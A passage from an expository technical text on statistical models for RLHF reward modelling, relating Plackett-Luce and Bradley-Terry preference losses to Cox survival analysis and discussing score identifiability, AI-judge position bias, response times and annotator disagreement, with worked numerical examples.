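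Position can also affect a choice when the judge considers every response. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) tested AI judges by showing them each pair of responses in both orders. In 15.0% of comparisons, the judges chose whichever response was shown first both times, and in 4.2% they chose whichever was shown second. Only 64.8% of verdicts stayed the same after the swap. The effect was smaller in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), where AI judges ranked five responses at a time. The judges ranked a response first between 17.9% and 22.4% of the time, depending on its position. If position had no effect, the expected rate would be 20%.

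Randomising the order prevents position from consistently favouring one response, but some bias remains. If appearing first doubles a response's weight, A beats C 89% of the time when it comes first and 67% when it comes second. The average is 78%, which gives odds of 3.5 instead of the correct 4. Adding a position term to the reward during training, and leaving it out when scoring new responses, restores the correct odds.

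## What the fitted scores do and do not determine

Suppose that every choice set is recorded and annotators follow the Plackett-Luce model exactly. With enough data, the partial likelihood determines the reward differences between responses to the same prompt, as long as comparisons link those responses. If annotators only compare A with B and C with D, the difference between A and C stays unknown. No amount of data determines the overall level of the scores for each prompt, or the size of the differences in any unit other than the scale of the annotators' noise.

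### A constant for each prompt cancels

Take any function c(x) of the prompt and add it to the reward of every response to prompt x. This multiplies all the weights for that prompt by exp(c(x)). For the m-th pick of a top-k record, the probability becomes

exp(c(x)) w_σ(m) / [exp(c(x)) × (w_σ(m) + … + w_σ(k) + W_U)]

The factor exp(c(x)) cancels in every pick, so the likelihood of a single best choice, a top-k list or a full ranking doesn't change. For example, the record "A, then B" still has probability 1/4 if the usual weights become 40, 20, 10 and 10, because 40/80 × 20/40 = 1/4.

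DPO relies on this cancellation. Its implied reward includes a normalising constant that is impractical to compute because it sums over every possible response to the prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) shows that the constant drops out of the likelihood for full rankings as well as pairs, because it depends only on the prompt.

Adding the same constant to every score does not change the full-ranking likelihood, as *Steered Not Stirred* notes, so full rankings do not determine the level of the scores. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, claims that pairwise models learn only differences in reward, while listwise models, which train on whole rankings, "learn absolute reward scale". If this refers to the level of the scores, it contradicts the Plackett-Luce formula in the same section. The guide's sample code subtracts the log-sum-exp of the remaining scores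 from the score of each pick, so adding 10 to every score raises both terms by 10 and leaves the loss unchanged. Earlier in the same chapter, Roitman warns that raw rewards can have an arbitrary scale and offset.

The claim might instead be about the sizes of the gaps, since Roitman also writes that a ranking captures how much better first place is than third. But a single ranking contains only an order. With rankings, as with pairs, we infer gap sizes from how often the order changes between judgements, so full rankings estimate the same gaps as pairs, but more precisely.

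### Good and bad choice sets look alike

Suppose that one prompt has four excellent responses and another has four poor ones, with the same reward differences within each set. Annotators then choose in the same way on both prompts, and the likelihood is no lower if the model gives the best poor response the same score as the best excellent one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, makes the same point about pairwise comparisons and warns that a reward model is not an absolute measurement device.

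Adding a term c(x) that depends only on the prompt often does no harm. Choosing the best of several responses to one prompt depends only on the differences between their scores. In reinforcement learning, adding c(x) changes the average reward by the same amount whatever the language model does, so the best behaviour stays the same, provided the model's responses don't influence which prompts come next.

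The level matters when a developer compares scores across prompts, for example to keep the best responses in a large dataset or to send every response that scores below a threshold to a human. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) tested the first use on 378 prompts from the HelpSteer dataset, each with four responses that people had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. For each of six reward models, it kept the 30% of responses that scored highest. The kept responses had average ratings of 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection and 3.73 for a selection by the ratings themselves.

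Most of the shortfall came from keeping too many responses to some prompts and too few to others. This accounted for 0.36 to 0.48 points, while errors in ranking responses to the same prompt accounted for less than 0.06. Both figures include some rating noise because only one person rated each response.

### Where the level comes from

The scores still contain some information about the level. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also subtracted from each score the average score of separately generated responses to the same prompt, which preserves the order within every prompt. The average rating of the kept responses then fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points. For the three of the six models trained only on pairwise preferences, it fell by 0.15 to 0.33 points, so their levels were useful even though the training loss doesn't constrain them.

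One likely source is the network's shared parameters. If a reward model learns from many prompts that answers with a worked example tend to beat answers without one, it will probably give worked examples a similar bonus everywhere. A prompt whose four responses all include one then gets a higher average score than a prompt where none do. That difference may be reasonable, but no comparison in the data tests it. It can also be misleading, because if longer answers tend to win, prompts that call for long answers may get high scores whatever the quality of the responses.

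Score levels seem to vary too much between prompts. On HelpSteer2, differences between prompts accounted for 34% to 64% of the variance in the six models' scores but essentially none of the variance in human ratings. Much of this variation between prompts remained when Modrzejewski and Radzikowski replaced every prompt with one fixed instruction, so some of it comes from the text of the responses. On the original HelpSteer, the correlation between a prompt's average score and its average human rating was between 0.40 and 0.58, and the same replacement cut it to between −0.03 and 0.15. The part of the level that tracks human ratings therefore depends on the model having the actual prompt as input.

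Regularisation also affects the level of the scores. Roitman describes a training option that penalises average rewards that differ from zero, which fixes the offset by convention. If the penalty applies to each pair separately, it also pulls the average rewards for prompts with good responses and prompts with bad ones towards the same level.

### Most responses appear only once

Reward differences within a prompt also depend on how the reward model generalises, because a response usually appears in only one annotation. The record "A is best" does not by itself determine a finite gap between A and the other responses, or any order among B, C and D.

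A trained network nevertheless gives all four responses finite scores, usually in a definite order, because it was trained on similar responses that won and lost on other prompts. If concise answers usually beat rambling ones there, the network will tend to score a concise B above a rambling C. This ordering is a prediction, and accuracy on held-out top choices would hardly test it. A developer who needs the order of weaker responses should collect some human comparisons between them to test it.

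The sizes of the gaps are at least as uncertain as the order. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, point out that preference strength is hard to infer from choices alone when each comparison appears only once. They credit the smoothness of neural networks with keeping the gaps finite and meaningful.

### Rewards are measured in units of noise

Suppose that an annotator's impression of response i is u_i + τε_i, where u_i is its quality on some fixed scale, ε_i is the standard Gumbel noise and τ describes how noisy the annotator is. Dividing every impression by τ doesn't change their order, so the learned reward is

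r_i = u_i / τ

The choices determine only this ratio. If the quality differences stay the same and only the noise changes, the running example becomes:

| Noise τ | Weights of A, B, C and D | Probability that A is best | Learned gap between A and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16, 4, 1, 1 | 0.73 | 2.77 |
| 1 | 4, 2, 1, 1 | 0.50 | 1.39 |
| 2 | 2, 1.4, 1, 1 | 0.37 | 0.69 |

Agreement rates between annotators give a rough idea of the typical score gap. If every pair had the same gap, two annotators would agree 73% of the time with a gap of 1.65, and 60% of the time with a gap of 0.96. InstructGPT's labellers agreed 73% of the time.

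The scale matters when the reward is combined with another term, such as the penalty that reinforcement learning usually includes for moving too far from the starting model. Halving every reward has the same effect as doubling that penalty. If annotators are twice as noisy on legal questions as on coding questions, the learned reward gaps between legal answers will be half as large for the same difference in quality, and training will put less weight on improving legal answers.

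Some training methods remove both the level and the scale of the scores. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) subtracts the average score of the responses sampled for a prompt and divides by the standard deviation of those scores. But this gives a prompt whose responses barely differ in score the same influence as one whose responses differ greatly.

### Breslow's baseline estimator

In survival analysis, the level that the partial likelihood leaves out is part of the baseline hazard. Breslow, whose approximation for tied events came up earlier, also proposed a way to estimate the baseline once the scores are known. At each event time t_k, let d_k be the number of events and let W_k be the total weight of the risk set. The cumulative baseline hazard up to time t is then

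H_0(t) = sum over event times t_k ≤ t of d_k / W_k

and the probability that item i has had no event by time t is exp(−w_i H_0(t)).

Suppose every patient in the five-patient study has weight 1. Five patients were at risk at the first death and three at the second, so H_0 at month 8 is 1/5 + 1/3 = 0.53. The estimated chance of surviving past month 8 is exp(−0.53), or 59%, slightly above the Kaplan-Meier estimate of 53%.

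The estimator combines the fitted weights with a baseline to predict survival times, which can be observed. Multiplying every weight by 10 divides the estimated baseline by 10, so the predictions don't change. The scale of the weights is therefore arbitrary, and the estimator doesn't determine a true value of c(x).

Wu and Chappell (2026), in *Estimating Baseline Survival Function in the Proportional Hazards Model Under Monotone Hazards*, set out the likelihood behind the baseline estimator. This likelihood uses the time at which each person had the event or left observation, but preference data contain only an order. Using the pick number as the time doesn't distinguish good choice sets from bad ones, because the first pick happens at time 1 in both. If the weights in each set are 4, 2, 1 and 1, the estimated baseline after the first pick is 1/8 for both.

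The estimator also needs a reasonable number of events. Xia, Ning and Huang (2018), in *Empirical Comparison of the Breslow Estimator and the Kalbfleisch Prentice Estimator*, simulated studies in which a quarter of the patients were censored. In one setting, the estimator overstated survival probabilities by up to about 0.05 with 20 patients and 0.01 with 100. A best-of-four annotation has one event and three censored responses, so a baseline estimated separately for each annotation would be very imprecise.

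### Ratings as event times

Nagpal suggests filling the gap with pointwise ratings, in which people score each response separately. Nagpal's version of the partial likelihood removes the lowest-utility response first, so the ratings have to be reversed to match a best-first ranking. On a five-point scale, the event time could be 6 minus the rating, so that a top rating becomes the earliest event.

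Suppose two prompts have the same fitted weights, 4, 2, 1 and 1, but people rate the responses to the first prompt much more highly:

| | Ratings of A, B, C and D | Times | Estimated baseline at time 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 5, 4, 3, 3 | 1, 2, 3, 3 | 1/8 + 1/4 + 2/2 = 1.375 |
| Prompt 2 | 3, 2, 1, 1 | 3, 4, 5, 5 | 1/8 = 0.125 |

An event by time 3 means a rating of at least 3. A response of weight 1 has an estimated 75% probability of getting such a rating for the first prompt and 12% for the second. The rankings are identical, so this difference comes entirely from the ratings.

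Nagpal doesn't test the proposal. The proposal requires a rating of 3 to mean the same thing for every prompt and annotator, because otherwise responses scored by a strict annotator would look worse than they are. Ziegler and colleagues turned to comparisons partly because people struggled to give consistent absolute scores. A five-point scale also produces many ties. If a developer already has ratings for every response, training on them directly may be simpler.

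Modrzejewski and Radzikowski did this with a loss that penalises both errors in the rating differences within a prompt and the gap between the prompt's average score and its average rating. They trained small models on 5,239 HelpSteer prompts in three ways: with the correct average ratings, with the average ratings shuffled between prompts, and without the penalty on the gap between averages. They then kept the top-scoring 30% of responses to 1,123 new prompts.

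For the larger, 1.7-billion-parameter model, the correct averages raised the average rating of the kept responses by 0.12 points compared with no averages and by 0.11 compared with shuffled ones. The smaller model improved by similar amounts. Without the averages, the larger model was slightly more accurate at comparing responses to the same prompt (76.1% compared with 75.3%), so a benchmark based only on such comparisons would have ranked the version that was worse for filtering higher. It isn't clear how much better filtering helps the language models trained on the filtered data. In a preliminary test, models trained on data filtered with raw scores did no better than those trained on data filtered with the prompt averages removed from the scores.

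Comparisons between responses to different prompts could also supply the level. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) notes that the theory doesn't require both responses to share a prompt. Each cross-prompt comparison gives evidence about the difference between two prompts' values of c(x), and enough of them can link all the prompts, leaving one constant for the whole dataset. The paper also shows that such comparisons tend to involve larger reward gaps, which are easier to judge. If prompts vary in level as much as responses vary within a prompt, the average gap is about 1.4 times as large. But annotators would need a clear standard to decide whether a poem is better than an answer to a coding question. A stop option avoids this problem if annotators' standards stay fixed.

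### Response times

The time an annotator takes to choose is not the event time that Breslow's estimator needs, because real decision times don't behave like the clocks in the race. With a constant baseline hazard of 1, the average time until the first ring is one divided by the total weight. Two responses of weight 4 would therefore produce a choice after 0.125 units on average, while A and C, with weights 4 and 1, would take 0.2. Kaufmann and colleagues cite psychological research showing that people instead tend to decide faster when their preference is stronger, so a choice between two equally good responses should be slow. Response times are therefore better suited to measuring the gap between two responses than their overall quality.

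ResponseRank groups comparisons into strata, for example by annotator, because some annotators respond faster than others. Within each stratum, it ranks the comparisons from fastest to slowest and adds an artificial item with a fixed score of zero to the end of the ranking. The score of a comparison is the reward of the chosen response minus the reward of the rejected one, and training maximises the Plackett-Luce probability of the ranking.

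Suppose an annotator quickly chooses A over C and then takes longer to choose A over B. The exponentials of the two reward differences are 4 and 2, and the artificial item has weight 1, so the ranking has probability

4/(4 + 2 + 1) × 2/(2 + 1) = 0.38

When the stratum contains only one comparison, the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry. Like Cox's method, the formula uses only the order of the times, so the loss doesn't change if an annotator takes twice as long over everything.

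A stratum can include comparisons from different prompts, so ResponseRank provides evidence about whether the gap between responses to one prompt is larger than the gap on another. It provides no evidence about the overall level of scores for each prompt, because c(x) cancels within each comparison. Kaufmann and colleagues acknowledge that if a dataset never compares poems with code, it provides no basis for comparing their utilities.

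In simulations with 50 training comparisons, ResponseRank needed 61% to 83% of the data to match Bradley-Terry's accuracy. On the full data, ResponseRank's accuracy was 78% to 82%, and Bradley-Terry's was 76% to 78%. When simulated annotators worked at different speeds, removing stratification by putting all the comparisons in one stratum lowered ResponseRank's accuracy to between 70% and 73%, below Bradley-Terry's.

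Real response times didn't help. Kaufmann and colleagues trained reward models on MultiPref, a dataset with 5,323 prompts and four human judgements of each pair of responses, and tried several measures of preference strength. These are the average scores over 30 runs on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models:

| Training method | RewardBench 2 score |
|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 52.6 |
| ResponseRank, random order | 47.7 |
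| ResponseRank, response time | 47.2 |
| ResponseRank, strength stated by the annotator | 53.2 |
| ResponseRank, agreement between annotators | 55.6 |

Response times did no better than a random order. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that the recorded times were a poor measure because they also included the time annotators spent on extra questions and written justifications. Stated strength, recorded as "slight" or "clear", produced a gain too small to distinguish from chance.

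Agreement between annotators gave the best result and matched Bradley-Terry's final score with about 30% fewer pairs. But measuring agreement took four judgements per pair, while the Bradley-Terry model trained on one, so the agreement version needed about 2.8 times as many judgements to reach the same score.

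## When annotators disagree or hazards are not proportional

If annotators follow the Plackett-Luce model, first choices, top-two lists and full rankings all lead to the same reward differences, and recording more picks only makes the fitted rewards more precise. If the model is wrong, the three kinds of data can lead to different rewards, and sometimes to a different order, no matter how much data a developer collects.

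### The same odds at every pick

This agreement depends on Luce's choice axiom, which economists call independence of irrelevant alternatives. The odds of picking A over B must not depend on what else is available. For rankings, Allison and Christakis add that the odds must not depend on which items a person has already picked, how many, or in what order. In the race of alarm clocks, this means that the hazards stay proportional throughout. If A's clock is twice as likely as B's to ring first, it must still be twice as likely to ring next after any other clocks have rung.

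Near-duplicate responses break this rule, as in the earlier example where A has weight 4, B has weight 2 and annotators also see a paraphrase of A, called A2 here. Two thirds of annotators rank A and A2 above B, in either order, and the other third put B first. These are the reward differences between A and B that a developer would learn from unlimited data of each kind:

| Record and loss | A's reward minus B's |
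|---|---|
| First choice from A, A2 and B, softmax | 0 |
| Full ranking, split into all pairs | 0.69 |
| Full ranking, Plackett-Luce | 1.01 |

Each of the three responses comes first in a third of the rankings, so first choices alone make them look equally good. Pairwise comparisons recover the correct difference between A and B because A beats B in two thirds of the rankings. The Plackett-Luce loss overstates this difference because A2 always beats B for second place once an annotator has picked A. The odds of A2 over B therefore rise from even at the first pick to infinite at the second.

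In this example, the clocks of A, A2 and B have proportional hazards when each is considered separately. But A and A2 ring together, so when one rings, the other's hazard changes. The Plackett-Luce model requires the stronger condition that the hazards stay proportional given everything picked so far.

### Nagpal's argument about polarised preferences

Nagpal argues that Plackett-Luce models will probably misestimate preferences on polarising subjects, because people's differing tastes violate proportional hazards. The argument uses stochastic dominance, where one response dominates another if, for every level of utility, it is at least as likely to exceed that level.

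Under proportional hazards, the response with the larger weight dominates. The probability that response i's clock has not rung by time t is exp(−w_i H_0(t)), and a larger w_i lowers it at every t, so the curves for two responses never cross. If half the annotators love a response and half hate it, its curve can cross that of a response everyone finds acceptable, in which case no constant ratio of hazards can produce both curves.

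Crossing curves rule out proportional hazards, but hazards can also be non-proportional when the curves never cross. For example, adding a fixed bonus to a response's utility produces dominance under any noise distribution, but it produces proportional hazards for every size of bonus only if the noise is Gumbel.

A single pair of responses has one win rate, and the Bradley-Terry model can match any win rate strictly between 0 and 1, even when the responses' curves cross. Nagpal illustrates the violation with such a pair and writes that Plackett-Luce can't recover the preference between them, which is too strong. The violation causes problems when the same scores have to explain choices from larger sets, or several pairs at once. Nagpal's paper contains no data or worked example, so it doesn't show how large the errors can be.

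### A compromise that nobody puts first

Suppose a prompt asks for advice on a divisive question. Response A takes one side, C takes the other, and B is a compromise. Half the annotators rank them A, B, C, and the other half rank them C, B, A. All the annotators are consistent and make no mistakes.

At the best fit, each response's expected number of picks equals its average actual number of picks. A and C appear symmetrically, so we can give both a weight of 1 and call B's weight v.

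If annotators record only their first choice, nobody picks B. The condition for B is

v / (2 + v) = 0

which only v = 0 satisfies, so B's reward falls towards minus infinity. The average loss is 1.10 when all three rewards are equal and 0.76 when B's is two points lower. It keeps falling towards 0.69 as B's reward drops further.

If annotators record full rankings, everyone picks B second. The expected number of picks now has two terms, one for the choice among three responses and one for the choice between B and whichever side remains:

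v / (2 + v) + v / (1 + v) = 1

Multiplying out gives v² = 2. B's weight is therefore 1.41, and its reward is 0.35 above the other two.

If the developer splits the rankings into all their pairs, A and B each beat the other in half the rankings, and the same is true of B and C and of A and C. The Bradley-Terry loss therefore makes the three rewards equal.

The fitted rewards also depend on whether the model builds rankings from the best item down or from the worst item up. Reversing every ranking leaves this dataset unchanged, so the worst-first model gives B an elimination rate of 1.41 and puts its reward 0.35 below the others.

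None of these fits describes the annotators well. The best-first model fitted to full rankings gives each of the two observed rankings a probability of 17%, although each occurs half the time. It also predicts that B will be ranked first 41% of the time, although no annotator ranks it first.

A trained network will still give B a finite score, but if compromise answers rarely come first on divisive prompts, training on first choices will lower the scores of answers like them.

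The conflict remains when some people put the compromise first. Suppose 40% rank A, B, C, another 40% rank C, B, A, and the remaining 20% put B first and split evenly over the other two. B's reward relative to the others is −0.69 when the model is fit to first choices, +0.62 when it is fit to full rankings, and +0.41 when it is fit to all the pairs. A system that selects the highest-scoring response would therefore choose A or C using the fit to first choices, and B using either of the other fits.

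In this version, 60% of annotators prefer B to A, and 60% prefer B to C. Voting theorists call B a Condorcet winner because a majority prefers it to each alternative. In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) explain that a reward model may not give the Condorcet winner the highest score if preferences don't fit the Bradley-Terry model. They prove that the Condorcet winner will get the highest score if each comparison has a single label, as in many preference datasets. When a comparison has several labels, they suggest replacing them with the majority label before training.

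The guarantee for single labels is weaker than it sounds because the "majority" for each pair is one person. The Condorcet winner is then the response that won all its recorded comparisons, which may not be the one most people prefer. A majority vote of several people gets closer to the population's view, but it gives a 51% majority the same label as a unanimous one. Like a perfect judge's labels, these don't show how large the reward differences are.

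### The fitted reward depends on where recording stops

Survival analysts have studied the same dependence on where observation stops. In 1986, Struthers and Kalbfleisch showed that when the proportional hazards model is wrong, the partial likelihood estimate still converges as the data grow, but to a value defined only implicitly, as the solution of an equation. AdamO, a contributor to a statistics forum, writes out this equation and describes the solution as a kind of time-averaged hazard ratio.

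The two conditions for B's weight are small examples of such an equation. Each sets the model's expected number of picks, summed over the risk sets in the data, equal to the observed number. Recording only the first choice removes the second risk set from the equation, which changes the solution.

A developer who mixes the two kinds of record will get an answer in between. Suppose a randomly chosen share s of annotators give full rankings and the rest give only a first choice. The condition becomes

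v / (2 + v) + s × v / (1 + v) = s

| Share giving full rankings | B's reward minus A's |
|---|---|
| 0% | minus infinity |
| 10% | −1.69 |
| 50% | −0.25 |
| 67% | 0 |
| 100% | +0.35 |

The rows differ only in how much ranking the developer paid for, and the annotators' opinions are the same in all of them. The censoring is independent because the annotators who rank everything are chosen at random. But unless the model is correct, independent censoring does not guarantee that stopping early does no harm.

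Medical trials have the same problem when a treatment's effect changes over time. *Censoring, Competing Events, and Multistate Models* (Gorfine and Nevo, 2026) explains that the Cox estimate is then a weighted average of the changing effect, with weights that depend on who remains under observation. Estimates from two trials with the same underlying effect can converge to different values if the trials lose patients at different times or follow them for different periods. One remedy the paper describes is to end follow-up at the same time in both trials and allow no other censoring.

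The counterpart for preference data is to compare reward models only when their annotators recorded the same number of picks from choice sets of the same size. The results are then comparable but not necessarily correct. Robust standard errors don't correct the estimate either, because they only describe uncertainty about the value it converges to, which may not be the value the developer wants.

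### Why differences between people look like changing hazards

In the compromise example, the odds change between the first pick and the second, although no annotator's tastes do. This happens because only annotators who picked A first then choose between B and C, and all of them dislike C. Only those who picked C first then choose between B and A.

Patients differ in ways that researchers don't measure, and the frailest tend to die first. *The built-in selection bias of hazard ratios formalized using structural causal models* shows that such differences can make the observed hazard ratio vary over time even if the ratio is constant for each individual. The Cox estimate then depends on the pattern of censoring, even when the censoring is independent.

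Unmeasured differences also tend to shrink the estimates. *Effect of frailty on marginal regression estimates in survival analysis* (Henderson and Oman, 1999) shows that ignoring them biases Cox coefficients towards zero. Suppose the reward difference between two responses is 3 for half the annotators and 1 for the other half. The better response wins 95% of comparisons in the first group and 73% in the second, or 84% overall. Fitting the Bradley-Terry loss to these comparisons gives an estimated difference of 1.67, although the average is 2.

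Differences in strictness cancel within an annotation, so only differences in how annotators value one response relative to another cause this problem.

### Consistent annotators with the wrong noise

Annotators can also share the same tastes and still produce rewards that change with the number of picks. Yan and Yoo (2014) demonstrate this in *The seeming unreliability of rank-ordered data as a consequence of model misspecification*. In their example, three items have true utilities of 2.22, 1.11 and 0, and each person ranks them once by utility plus independent noise. The noise has the same variance as the Gumbel distribution but a different shape. These are the utilities that the Plackett-Luce model would estimate from unlimited data, with the third item fixed at zero:

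| Noise and record | First item | Second item |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, first choices | 2.21 | 1.27 |
| Uniform, full rankings | 1.85 | 0.88 |
| Normal, first choices | 2.33 | 1.30 |
| Normal, full rankings | 1.97 | 0.95 |

Full rankings give smaller values in both cases. With uniform noise, however, the gap between the first two items rises slightly, from 0.94 to 0.96, while the gap between the second and third falls from 1.27 to 0.88.

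Here, the model fitted to first choices also predicts future first choices better than the model fitted to full rankings. With uniform noise, the true probability of choosing the worst item is 7.3%. The first-choice model gives exactly this figure, while the full-ranking model gives 10.3%. The full-ranking model is also fitted to how often each item is in the top two, and no single set of scores can match both those frequencies and the first-choice frequencies.

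This complicates the earlier finding that full rankings contain much more information. If the noise is close to Gumbel, the extra precision is worth having. But with a very large dataset, random error becomes small, and the bias from assuming the wrong noise distribution can matter more. A developer who needs a reward model only to predict which response people will choose as best may then prefer to train on first choices alone.

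### Comparing early and late picks

The model assumes the same rewards at every pick, so we can test it by comparing rewards estimated from early picks with those estimated from late ones. Marketing researchers and economists noticed in the 1980s that these estimates often differ. Yan and Yoo trace the finding to a 1982 paper by Chapman and Staelin, and several later studies found that estimates changed as they included more of the ranking. Hausman and Ruud developed tests for the problem in *Specifying and testing econometric models for rank-ordered data* (1987) and observed that the estimates often shrank steadily with each added rank, as if people's choices became noisier further down the list.

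Allison and Christakis give a version of the test that runs in Cox regression software. The analyst creates a marker that is 0 for early picks and 1 for late ones, multiplies it by the indicator for each item, and adds these products to the model. If the rewards are the same throughout, the products should all have coefficients of zero. In their survey of physicians, Allison and Christakis split the eight ranks between the fourth and fifth. The test statistic was 74.3 with seven degrees of freedom. A value this large would occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 surveys if the model were correct.

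Such results may arise because people rank their favourites carefully and the rest carelessly, or because the relative values of the items change between stages. Carelessness should pull the late estimates towards zero, because random choices make all items look alike. The physicians' estimates barely shrank, with a standard deviation of 0.81 for early picks and 0.77 for late ones. Most of the change could instead come from a single treatment, antibiotics, rising in value relative to the others at the later stage.

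The second explanation is that people differ. Allison and Christakis note that differences between individuals can produce an apparent change between early and late ranks, though they omit the proof. The example with the compromise is an extreme case. No annotator picks B first and all of them pick it second, even though each follows one fixed ranking exactly.

In *The Exploded Logit Model*, Betancourt (2025) describes another possibility, in which behaviour depends on rank. A racing driver in first place may drive less aggressively than one further back. Similarly, an annotator might choose the best response for its insight and order the rest by how many errors they contain.

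The test can't distinguish between these explanations, and shrinking estimates don't prove carelessness, because assuming the wrong noise distribution can also shrink them. Asking some annotators to rank the same responses again after a delay would help separate carelessness from disagreement. Careless annotators will order the lower responses differently the second time, while annotators with firm but opposing tastes will repeat their own rankings.

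A wrong model can also pass the test. Suppose equal numbers of annotators rank three responses A, B, C, then B, C, A, and then C, A, B. The three responses get equal scores whether the model is fitted to early picks, late picks or pairs. But A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in two thirds of the rankings, and no set of scores can describe this cycle.

Most responses in preference data appear in only one annotation, so a reward model can't estimate separate early and late rewards for each response. A developer can instead fit a single factor that multiplies all the rewards in the later picks and check whether it differs from 1, or test whether a feature such as length has a different effect in those picks. The standard errors should be clustered by annotator.

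What to do after a failed test depends on the cause. Dropping the lower ranks is appropriate if annotators ranked carelessly, but if they disagreed, it would send the compromise response's reward towards minus infinity, so a developer should rule out disagreement first. If the later ranks don't look careless and the early and late orders are reasonably similar, Allison and Christakis see little danger in ignoring the discrepancy.

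### What first choices cannot reveal

A dataset with only first choices has no late picks to compare. If many annotators choose from the same set, the Plackett-Luce model will also fit their first-choice frequencies exactly, whatever process produced them. If each response i is chosen first with frequency f_i > 0, setting r_i = log f_i reproduces these frequencies.

Recording more of each ranking allows more thorough tests of the model. With four responses, the model has three adjustable reward differences. The first-choice frequencies also have three free values, because they must add up to 1, so they leave none for testing the model. Ordered top-two lists have 11 free values, and full rankings have 23.

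Tsiatis (1975) proved a closely related result for survival data in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks*. An animal could die of several causes, but researchers observe only the cause that killed it and its age at death. They want to know how long it would live if only one cause existed. Tsiatis showed that a model with independent causes can reproduce any such data exactly, so a good fit is no evidence that the causes are independent.

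The resulting errors can be large. In Tsiatis's example, an animal exposed only to the first cause has a 45% chance of surviving to age 8. If the two causes are related but an analyst assumes they are independent, the calculated chance is 24% when the relationship is weak and 2% when it is strong. Both calculations fit the observed deaths perfectly.

The first pick in a ranking corresponds to the cause of death that occurs first, and removing a response from the choice set corresponds to removing a cause. When annotators choose among A, its paraphrase A2 and B, each response is picked a third of the time, and equal rewards fit these choices perfectly. The model then predicts that A will beat B half the time if A2 is removed, but the true figure is two thirds.

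A developer can detect the error by changing the choice set. Under the Cox model, if some annotators see all three responses and others see only A and B, the odds of choosing A over B should be the same in both groups. This test uses only first choices, but it requires several judgements of the same responses.

Differences in the items' recorded characteristics can also help. *The identifiability of the competing risks model* (1989) gives conditions under which the negative result no longer holds when such characteristics are available, for a class of models that includes proportional hazards. A reward model has a similar advantage because it is fitted to choices from thousands of different sets, using the text of the responses. But this advantage depends on the assumed form of the model, so it provides weaker evidence than changing the choice set directly.

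### Separate rewards for different annotators

If annotators disagree, the most direct remedy is to give them different rewards. A mixture model assumes a small number of annotator types, each with its own Plackett-Luce weights. With two types that make up shares π_1 and π_2 of the population, the likelihood for one annotator is

π_1 × P_1(all of the annotator's records) + π_2 × P_2(all of the annotator's records)

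where P_1 and P_2 use the weights of the two types. Two types can fit the example with the compromise as closely as we like, with one type ranking A, B, C and the other C, B, A.

A mixture has more parameters than a single model, so it needs richer data. For two types of annotator judging one set of four responses, the mixture has seven parameters: three reward differences for each type and one for the proportion of annotators in each type. First choices provide only three free frequencies, too few to determine seven parameters. Full rankings provide 23, which is enough by this count but doesn't guarantee a unique solution.

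The other source of information is repeated judgements by the same person. In the earlier example, half the annotators prefer short answers four times in five and the other half prefer long ones as often. If one person judges two similar comparisons, the two choices agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%. If two randomly chosen people judge them, the choices agree only 50% of the time. The gap shows that there are different types of annotator, and measuring it requires annotator identifiers and more than one comparison per person.

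A developer can also include annotators' characteristics in the model. Allison and Christakis added the physicians' age and sex to theirs, multiplying each by the treatment indicators. Men and women appeared to differ, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after controlling for age. Age had a clear effect. With each additional year, the odds of preferring to withdraw drugs that raise blood pressure rather than antibiotics fell by about 2%.

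If each annotator makes enough judgements, a model can include separate preferences for each one, such as weights for length or caution, with the weights drawn from a shared distribution. This is more practical with the Community Alignment dataset, which averages about 65 comparisons per person, than with datasets where people judge only a few prompts.

Separate rewards describe the disagreement, but someone still has to decide how to combine the groups' preferences when choosing which response a system should give. Xiao and colleagues propose group preference matching, a criterion under which the system's distribution of responses should treat the subgroups fairly. They prove that the standard method, which uses a single reward model, fails to meet it.

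### Allowing for careless lower ranks

Careless annotators need a different model. The simplest one multiplies all the rewards by a factor that can fall from one pick to the next, so that later choices become more random. Yan and Yoo point out that if the rewards change between picks, no single draw of noisy utilities can produce the ranking; the annotator has to form a new impression at each pick.

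This model can't properly correct for disagreement between annotators. It would fit the compromise example only if the factor for the second pick were negative, which would mean that annotators deliberately choose the response they like less.

People also differ in how carefully they rank. Fok, Paap and van Dijk (2012), in *A rank-ordered logit model with unobserved heterogeneity in ranking capabilities*, warn that using complete rankings can substantially bias the estimates if some people can't perform the ranking task. Their model estimates how many ranks people can give reliably. In the running example, the order A, B, C, D has probability 1/8 for an annotator who can rank all four responses. For an annotator who can identify only the best and orders the rest at random, the probability is 1/2 × 1/6, or 1/12. The likelihood averages these probabilities, weighted by the estimated share of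 each kind of annotator.

An earlier version by van Dijk, Fok and Paap (2007) reports a clear gain in precision over using first choices alone, if some people can rank. The method needs rankings that continue past the point where people become careless, so a developer who collects only top-two lists can't use it to study the third rank.

Careless ranking and differing tastes are hard to tell apart. *Modelling heterogeneity in rank-ordered data* (Vijfwinkel, 2017) compared a model of ranking ability with one in which tastes vary between people. The ability model did best when people differed in ranking ability or when their tastes differed only moderately, and the varying-tastes model did best otherwise. But the two models led to conflicting conclusions about which kind of difference was present, in both simulated and real data.

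### Choice models with changing odds

Other models drop independence of irrelevant alternatives. Stata's rank-ordered probit, for example, uses normally distributed noise that can be correlated between items. If the noise for A and A2 moves together, adding A2 takes choices mainly from A and leaves B's share almost unchanged. These correlations have to be estimated, and because most responses in reward model data appear only once, the estimates would have to be based on something observable, such as the similarity of the texts. Computation also takes longer with more ties, so the probit is less convenient for top-k data in which many responses share last place.

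The Mallows model also lets the odds depend on the choice set, and it did well in Tang and Feng's training experiments, but it doesn't solve the problem of polarised annotators. It assumes one central ranking and makes other rankings less likely the more pairs they reverse. In the example with the compromise, every pair is evenly split, so all six central rankings fit equally badly, and the best Mallows fit gives each ranking a probability of 1/6.

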